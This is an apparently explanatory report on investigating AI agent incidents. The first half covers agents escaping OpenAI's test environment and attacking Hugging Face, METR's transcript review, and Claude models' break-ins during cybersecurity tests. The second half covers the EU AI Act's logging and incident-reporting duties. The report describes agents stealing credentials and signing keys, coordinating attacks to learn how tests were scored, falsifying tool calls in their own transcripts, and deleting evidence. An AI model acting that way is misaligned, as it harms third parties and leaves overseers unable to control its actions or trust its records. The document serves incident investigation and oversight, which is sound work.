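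They decoded more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that the payloads matched its own evidence and described them as duplicates of ones it already had. They may therefore add little to Hugging Face's reconstruction, but they let outsiders check part of it. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on another public source, more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories.

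### What shared credentials did to attribution

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so a log entry under that credential shows that a workload in the research environment made the request, but not which one. The agents also created their own accounts, and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made.

OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads when it rebuilt Artifactory, which should have improved attribution. But according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the agents found a part of Artifactory that required no login, so messages posted there had no credential attached. OpenAI could still consult its transcripts, and in its report it attributes many steps of the attack to one model or the other.

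Hugging Face had no transcripts, and its logs could attribute the agents' actions to others. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could take them. Log entries under those tokens would point to users who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents later obtained one of Hugging Face's signing keys and made their own tokens, which its systems accepted as genuine. They also stole the credential of a connector that several internal clusters shared. A configuration error had given the connector full administrator rights, so the most powerful actions could appear under the name of an ordinary piece of infrastructure.

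This made the attackers almost impossible to count from Hugging Face's side, because one agent could use many identities and many agents could share one. The summary in Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent". METR, which had access to OpenAI's transcripts, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack.

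The copied credentials did, however, help link the two investigations. A stolen credential can work as an accidental correlation identifier. The agents had to present it to Hugging Face exactly as issued, and they stored copies where OpenAI later found them.

### What survived the rebuilding

Both companies had to remove the agents' access quickly, and rebuilding a machine usually destroys the evidence on it. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory before replacing it. This let its investigators later date the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April, more than two months before the first alert in June. According to Willison's timeline, compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference in August, OpenAI deleted the messages after the July outage. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI cleared the messages from the working system and kept the old storage.

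OpenAI also saved the files in the Organization 1 account before removing them from public view. Those files contained the credentials that led to the match. If the responders had deleted the files first, as postmark-mcp users were told to do with the malicious package, OpenAI might have had no reason to contact Hugging Face that day.

It is less clear what happened to the evidence on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI reinstalled the compromised ones from clean images and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, but OpenAI's report does not mention copying the disks first. The report's list of events also shows that storage volumes and containers created by agents were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the test runs. The entry doesn't identify who deleted them. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines too, and its disclosure does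 not mention copying disks either.

OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July but kept it in restricted storage. The stored model could matter as evidence, because investigators need to run the same model again to test an explanation of the agents' behaviour.

### Where the accounts differ

For the first weeks, Hugging Face, the victim, gave the public far more detail than OpenAI did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' publications on 29 July. Hugging Face's report doesn't independently confirm how the incident began, because its account of the escape from OpenAI's test environment cites OpenAI's own announcement.

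Hugging Face changed its description of the sandbox after publication. The first version, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, described the sandbox as hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure. The version that Schneier on Security quoted on 3 August attributed the sandbox to a user of that provider. An investigator would therefore have to ask that user for the application's logs and Modal, the provider, for the platform's logs.

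The other change concerned five datasets that the agents had accessed. Hugging Face originally stated that these datasets held solutions to the test tasks. In the later version, it says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to such solutions.

The companies also disagree about when the agents took over the sandbox. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with administrator rights to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's list puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. The earlier time is more convincing because Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox and OpenAI's own list shows an agent sharing instructions for the exploit at 03:32.

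The accounts differ more seriously on whether agents changed Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code), branches or changes to automated workflows. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change, and triggered an automated workflow that ran their code. The request was then closed and the branch deleted, without the change reaching any released software. If Hugging Face's reviewers examined only the branches that still existed, they could have missed the change. The repository's activity log, if Hugging Face kept one, should show whether the branch existed and which credential created and deleted it.

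## METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI: what outside investigators could establish

OpenAI held the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so outsiders could not check what it said about them. On 29 July 2026, it agreed to let three outsiders read the transcripts. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. METR also brought in Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

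The investigators' most important finding was the agents' motive, which Hugging Face's logs could not show. According to METR, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Many had impossible tasks but had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. They believed, however, that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, a check that OpenAI did not run.

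### The terms

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

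The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR therefore could not check OpenAI's account of its own conduct, such as when its staff first connected the attack with OpenAI's agents.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

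METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

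### How much of the evidence the investigators saw

The investigators worked from two collections. One was a copy of the Artifactory area that agents had used as their main message board, with about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix that agents put on their messages. METR sorted these into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, each of which agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR checked the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher, and they did not look like deliberate messages.

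The other collection contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied only about 80 transcripts at first, then some 200 more during the first visit. On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on around 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

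For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple text search for the board's location and the "zz" prefix. The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and had AI agents search every transcript for the action that wrote each one:

| Result | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Author and exact action found | 93 |
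| Author found, but the transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Author found, but a container reset removed the action | 2 |
| Likely author found, action missing for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Likely author of a script that sent the message found, but not the moment of sending | 1 |
| No author found | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, probably because two of them include the same message, which a background script sent after its author's transcript ended. In the text, METR counts 93 messages with an action, six with only an author and one with neither.

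The search found authors for 99 of 100 messages, so METR believes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. But some of those agents' transcripts have gaps. The search found the action that posted the message in 93 cases, so METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

Because the sample was only 100, the 93% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. Using a different method, METR also estimated that container resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with that range. But its first estimate by that method was 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for lowering it.

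The sample also can't measure what never reached the board. Agents passed files to each other through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could appear only among the transcripts OpenAI had selected earlier because they showed signs of intrusion.

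The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They also discovered that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work.

### Dating the agents' actions

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not add them within the available time and computing power. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 and, forty steps later, 14:20, METR would estimate 14:05 for the tenth step after the first reading. Many of these readings existed only because the agents had internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

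To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together. Where they were sparse, errors could be much larger, up to about nine hours.

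The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen the time, and METR's times were correct to within a few seconds. METR had estimated the times of the other ten, and its estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

An error of a few minutes hardly affects the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July, but it matters more for working out which agent did something first. Three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that publicised the idea did, but METR can't rule out that its reconstructed times are wrong. OpenAI supplied 20 exact times, which suggests that better evidence existed, at least for some actions, but was too slow or expensive to retrieve in bulk.

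### Could the agents have altered the records?

Agents ran in containers that sometimes reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. In its reasoning, one agent discussed messages it had written but could not remember sending. Without the board, the investigators would have had no sign of what was missing from the transcript.

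More worryingly, agents deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so that the transcript shows a command or result different from the real one. They did this to be able to deceive an imagined scorer. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the result "SPOOFTEST".

Larger hidden falsification seems unlikely. The agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts, and the agents discussed their experiments on the board and wrote about them in their reasoning, which they showed no interest in falsifying. METR also says it would expect to find some cases of moderate severity if agents had gone much further, and it found none. But its search missed at least one case it knew about, and a successful falsification might leave nothing to find.

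Agents also tried to delete evidence of their earlier actions. They could edit some log files inside their containers, but these edits didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a different mechanism. This is a large part of why the transcripts are still good evidence.

The message board had less protection. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory, which probably let them edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try and fail to do this earlier, and it thinks they had little reason to tamper with the board. But it had no transcripts from 19 July, so it couldn't check whether they had. Regularly copying the board to a place the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of this doubt.

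Despite these gaps, the transcripts provide some evidence on whether agents changed Hugging Face's source code, which the companies dispute. METR quotes the text that an agent attached to a draft request to change a private repository: "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". This supports OpenAI's version, although OpenAI also supplied the transcripts.

### AI analysts from the attackers' model family

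Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and nobody could have read them all in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as falsifying records or deceiving people, and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what came from three of the searches.

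The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the agent's point of view when reading about it. The analyst that described the draft request to Hugging Face's repository didn't make clear that the request was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too bad, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

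METR noticed no case of an analyst lying but is not confident it would have noticed one. This matters most for findings that something was rare or absent, such as METR's findings that agents hardly ever reasoned about hiding from people and that none tried to alert anyone to the attack. An analyst that shared the attackers' view of what was acceptable might miss the passages that would disprove the first finding. The count of agents on the board is less vulnerable to this problem because it relies more on simple text searches.

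Critics asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. METR did not say in its report whether it could have. Such a model would have made collusion less likely, though it could still have misread the agents' compressed, cryptic messages.

### Was the investigation independent?

METR calls the investigation a strong precedent. OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and invited them back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete.

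Critics object that OpenAI set the dates, limited the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the report. They add that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, while OpenAI gets public credit for an independent review. One critic wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. The same critic wants lawmakers to consider requiring such investigations after serious incidents.

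METR concedes part of this. It writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of data, but offered to publish without it if the report could state the limitation. OpenAI chose to publish without it, which was faster. In its next draft, METR warned that its transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then confirmed this and collected the rest. METR's insistence on describing the gap probably helped to close it, but the decision was OpenAI's. If OpenAI had refused, the report would have had nothing about successful falsification of transcripts.

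The critics have a stronger case about scope. The terms of the investigation excluded the question of whether OpenAI responded well, so the report offers almost no evidence on it. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, and its data checks would be hard to improve on in six days.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows that it is hard to predict from the terms alone how much the public will learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could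 and could not discuss. Neither project investigated an incident, but an incident report could have the same problem.

### What access investigators ask for

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR says investigators should establish how an agent behaved and what in its training caused the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

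*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) starts from the whole system around the model. It sorts the causes of incidents into factors in the system itself, such as its training data, circumstances, such as a malicious instruction in a web page, and errors in the agent's reasoning. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers and deployers should keep this material and provide it on request.

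| Kind of access | METR's proposal | Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan | What METR had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records of the agents' actions | Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate them | Activity logs, including reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, plus the message board |
| The models | Ability to run every model involved | Access to the system | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
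| Training | Searches of training data; ideally, experiments that remove parts of it | System documentation | Outside the agreed questions |
| Staff | Interviews | Not one of its main categories | Nine researchers |
| Tools and outside services | Not a main focus | Tool details and separate logs for each component | Hugging Face's published timeline, but not its logs |

METR's proposal is suited to finding out why a model misbehaves and whether it will do so again. In a case like the refund to the wrong Dana Reyes, the fault might lie in a database firm's server, and the tool records the framework calls for would be more useful. METR's report has a similar gap, because it relied on the two companies' own timelines for some technical details of the attack on Hugging Face's systems. An agent's transcript can't show everything that happened on the systems it attacked.

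### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic investigated its own models first and arranged for outsiders to investigate afterward. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published before the developer did.

| Incident | Who ran the test | Who investigated | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face, then METR and Redwood | Each company's own logs; transcripts and a message board copy that OpenAI gave METR |
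| Claude models' break-ins during security tests | Anthropic, with tests built by a partner | Anthropic, with a METR investigation agreed | Anthropic's transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5's actions in a UK test | UK AI Security Institute | The institute and Anthropic | Transcripts of the institute's runs |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 old transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

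Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes a much wider search. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Preparing evidence for outsiders had already uncovered an incident before METR could report anything from its investigation. But the wider search has the same weakness as METR's work at OpenAI, because a model from the developer's own family reviewed the transcripts.

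Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it reported that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described them that way. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. By then it had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. When Anthropic made the real internet easier to recognise, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

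METR could not run this kind of experiment on OpenAI's research model, so it could report the reasons that agents wrote down but not test whether those reasons affected their actions, as Anthropic could with its own model. Anthropic's access made it better able to explain why its models acted as they did, but it also had an obvious interest in the answer. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it. Its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows staff to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

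The UK institute reported its incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examined one of the nine transcripts in depth, reviewed the other eight, and published its assessment on 23 October alongside a second report by the institute.

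Here two organisations published separate accounts of the same incident, and the institute did not need the developer to tell it that something had gone wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. The transcripts of the original incident can't resolve this because they show only how Mythos 5 behaved.

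## The EU AI Act's logging and incident duties

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI agreed. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep some records of what their AI systems do and to give regulators access to those records. These duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't one, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not customer service.

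Suppose a private clinic in Vienna uses an agent to screen applicants for nursing jobs. A software firm built the agent and sells it under its own name. The agent runs on a rented model and calls two outside tool servers. A CV firm's server turns each CV into a list of jobs, dates and qualifications. A licence firm's server searches a register of nurses, but only by the applicant's current surname. It therefore reports nurses who registered before they married and changed their name as "not registered". The agent rejects these nurses, nearly all of whom are women.

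Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text of the Act. Under the Act's definitions, the software firm is the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The CV firm, the licence firm and the company that rents out the model are component suppliers.

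The CV firm may also have duties. If its server uses AI to read CVs, the server is an AI system too, and the CV firm is its provider. The Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks would probably cover a server that only turns text into structured fields, but probably not one that also scores applicants. Without the exemption, the CV firm would have to keep logs itself. This argument doesn't apply to the licence firm, whose server is an ordinary database search.

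### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and many pages still give that date. The Digital Omnibus amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists employment among the stand-alone uses for which the duties now start in December 2027.

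| Articles | Subject | Stand-alone systems | Systems in regulated products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 19, 26(6) | Recording events and keeping logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 21 | Authorities' access to the provider's logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 25(4) | Agreements with suppliers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | Reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2026, on paper |

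The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, delays only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed. The most sensible reading is that nobody has to report a recruitment incident under Article 73 before December 2027, though the text doesn't settle this.

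The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the logging rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

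This exemption is hard to apply to an agent, whose parts change often. A new model version or a third tool server might count as a significant design change, but the amendment has no test for this. The exemption gives the software firm a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

### What the system must be able to record

The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

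- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 sets a minimum for what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for recruitment would require a record of the register consulted and the recruiter who confirmed each rejection. Because no such list exists, the software firm has to decide for itself whether to log prompts, tool arguments and results.

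A regulator could argue that a log line reading "licence check, success, 14:03" is not enough, because the log has to help people identify risks and nobody could tell from that line that the agent was rejecting nurses because of their surnames. The software firm might reply that the line records an event, but the regulator would have the better argument.

Article 12 requires the system to be capable of logging, but the Act doesn't directly require the clinic to leave logging switched on. The clinic must, however, follow the software firm's instructions for use, which have to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The firm can therefore close the gap by adding a sentence to those instructions that tells the clinic to keep logging on.

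### Who must keep which records

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

| Record | Holder | Duty to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host's log of prompts, model output, tool calls and results | Software firm if it hosts the agent; clinic if it runs the agent itself | At least six months |
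| Model company's copy of prompts and output | Model company | None clear |
| How the CV firm's server read each CV | CV firm | None clear, unless its server is itself high-risk |
| How the licence firm's server searched the register, and what the register returned | Licence firm | None clear |
| Recruiter's confirmation of a rejection | Clinic | Clear only if the agent's own software logs it |
| Technical documentation | Software firm | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

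Six calendar months contain 181 to 184 days, slightly more than Microsoft's 180-day default for keeping Copilot's audit entries. A company that used Copilot for a high-risk purpose and never changed that setting would delete its entries a few days too early.

Six months of logs may be too little to reveal a pattern in recruitment. If somebody at the clinic notices after nine months that most of the rejected nurses had changed their names, the log entries for the first of them may have been lawfully deleted. The technical documentation would still exist, but it describes how the system should work and doesn't record what happened to a particular applicant. The Act ties the retention period to the system's purpose, so the clinic could argue for keeping logs longer because applicants have time to bring discrimination claims.

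### How large a gap "under their control" leaves

The Act doesn't define control. A better test than possession is whether a company can decide how long a log is kept or obtain a copy when it wants one. By that test, the software firm controls logs in rented storage, and the clinic controls any log it can download from the software firm's website. If control meant possession, the software firm could avoid Article 19 by storing its logs with a cloud company, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

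Even under this generous test, neither company with a duty controls the licence firm's internal log. It makes little difference whether the licence server counts as part of the high-risk system, because its log is either a system log that neither company controls or not a system log.

The host's log can narrow this gap, because all traffic between the agent and the licence server passes through the host. The log can show that the agent asked about "Anna Huber" and received "not registered". With a few hundred such entries and the applicants' CVs, an investigator could find the connection with changed surnames.

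Suppose the software firm avoids having this log by letting the model company call the licence server directly, as some providers' tools allow, and keeping no copy of the calls. Article 19 would then not oblige the firm to keep any record of them, because it would control none. But the firm would probably be in breach of Article 12, which requires the system as a whole to be able to record events relevant to risk, whoever supplies its parts.

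The host's log still does not show why the tool server returned "not registered". The server may have searched only by current surname, the register may have been out of date, or the server may have discarded a near match. The log is identical in all three cases, and only the licence firm or the operator of the register can tell which one occurred.

### What Article 25(4) adds

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement covers tools and services as well as AI components, so it applies to both tool servers. The Omnibus added AI models and made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable under the Act by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

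The software firm could use this agreement to require the licence firm to log every search and result, keep the entries for a year and hand them over after an incident. The Act doesn't require it to ask for any of this. The agreement has to give the software firm what it needs to fulfil its duties, but its duty to keep logs covers only those it already controls, so its duty to investigate is a better basis for asking. As the provider, it must carry out the necessary investigations after a serious incident, and it can't explain a wrong answer from the licence server without the licence firm's records.

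It is also unclear whether an authority could fine the licence firm for refusing to sign. The new rule on fines refers to "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and a firm that supplies only a database search is none of these. An authority could more easily fine the model company, because the definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models.

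Article 25(4) exempts tools, other than general-purpose models, that third parties make available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption has a limited effect on logs, because a company that runs open-source software on its own machines controls the output. But the company can't rely on a component's own log if the component is malicious, as `postmark-mcp` was.

An agent can also start using a tool that its provider doesn't know about. If the clinic connects a background-checking server through the Model Context Protocol, the software firm has no agreement with that server's operator and no reason to seek one. The clinic has no duty under Article 25(4) either, because the rule binds the provider and its suppliers. If adding the server counted as a substantial modification of the system, the clinic would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties,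 probably without intending to.

The same thing would happen if the clinic built its recruitment agent from a general-purpose one. A company that changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its new provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller of general-purpose agents can therefore avoid this duty to the clinic by including one sentence in its terms.

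The Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, to publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. Terms that set a retention period for tool servers' logs would help investigators more than the article does.

### Who can obtain the logs

Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request for a provider's logs, but only for those the provider controls. The deployer has a vaguer duty to cooperate with authorities in any action they take under the Act. If the clinic holds the only copy of the log, the authority would have to rely on that duty or on its general market surveillance powers.

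A national equality body might have the strongest interest in the logs, since the case concerns discrimination. The Omnibus directs such bodies to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. Equality bodies also keep any existing power to ask companies directly. The articles on logging do not entitle a rejected nurse to see the logs. Her best route may be data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them.

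For some systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model, the AI Office can order an operator to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. If the model company sold the recruitment agent, the AI Office could stop it from deleting logs after six months. In the clinic's case, the model and the agent come from different companies, so a national authority is in charge, and the amended Act gives national authorities no equally explicit power. Evidence from an agent assembled from several firms' parts may therefore be less protected than evidence from an agent built by a single firm.

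### Reporting and investigating a serious incident

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to serious harm to property or the environment, or to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Systematically rejecting qualified women because they changed their names would probably be such a breach.

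If the clinic notices the pattern, it must immediately inform the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The software firm must report to the authority as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

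| Incident | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The software firm would normally have 15 days to report, but it might have only two if the same fault had affected applicants in several countries. It is unlikely to have the licence firm's records by then, but the Act allows an incomplete first report. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report, and the host's log alone could establish that likelihood.

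After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a rule for preserving the scene of an accident, and it is a modest one:

- It requires notice, not permission. Once the software firm has told the authority, it may go ahead.
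- It covers investigations that change the system. Read literally, it doesn't cover an urgent repair, which can destroy just as much evidence.
- It protects the AI system and does not mention logs, so the six-month period presumably keeps running.
- It binds the provider. The licence firm could correct its surname search the next morning without telling anyone.

For an agent, the last weakness is the most serious, because repeating the search for Anna Huber after the correction would wrongly suggest that the model was at fault. To protect itself, the software firm can use the Article 25(4) agreement to require notice of such changes, and can ask the licence firm to save the old version, as OpenAI did with Artifactory's storage.

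### Standards and Commission guidance

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is one of two technical standards that should eventually fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), lists a voting period of 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. According to its abstract, the final draft of the same title provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

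EN 18229-1 is the European counterpart, intended to become a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft on 28 May 2026 as *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that both texts were unfinished, with the international one at the final-draft stage and the European one at the enquiry stage.

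VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* outlines the European draft. It covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what to put in the instructions for use. It also refers to the ISO/IEC standard.

Nobody can log everything, so it is reasonable to use risk management to choose which events to log, but the evidence then depends on which failures the provider foresaw. A software firm that hadn't thought of changed surnames could follow a careful procedure and still not log the name used in each search, which an investigator would need. If it had thought of them, it would log the name, and might well have fixed the problem before selling the agent. Recording the full arguments and result of every tool call is a safer default for an agent because nobody has to predict the failure.

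According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's new draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk coincided with the Omnibus in July 2026. The Omnibus extends the guidelines the Commission must issue to cover deployers' duties in Article 26 as well as suppliers' duties in Article 25. These guidelines would be the natural place to explain what "under their control" means when an agent calls outside servers. By 2 September 2027, three months before the logging duties begin, the Commission must also issue guidance, with a template, on providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale.

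The Act does not define agents as a separate category, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, as with any other AI system. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes, but these codes describe which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to check. For stand-alone systems, the list's application-specific codes currently cover only biometric systems, so the list has little effect on a recruitment agent.

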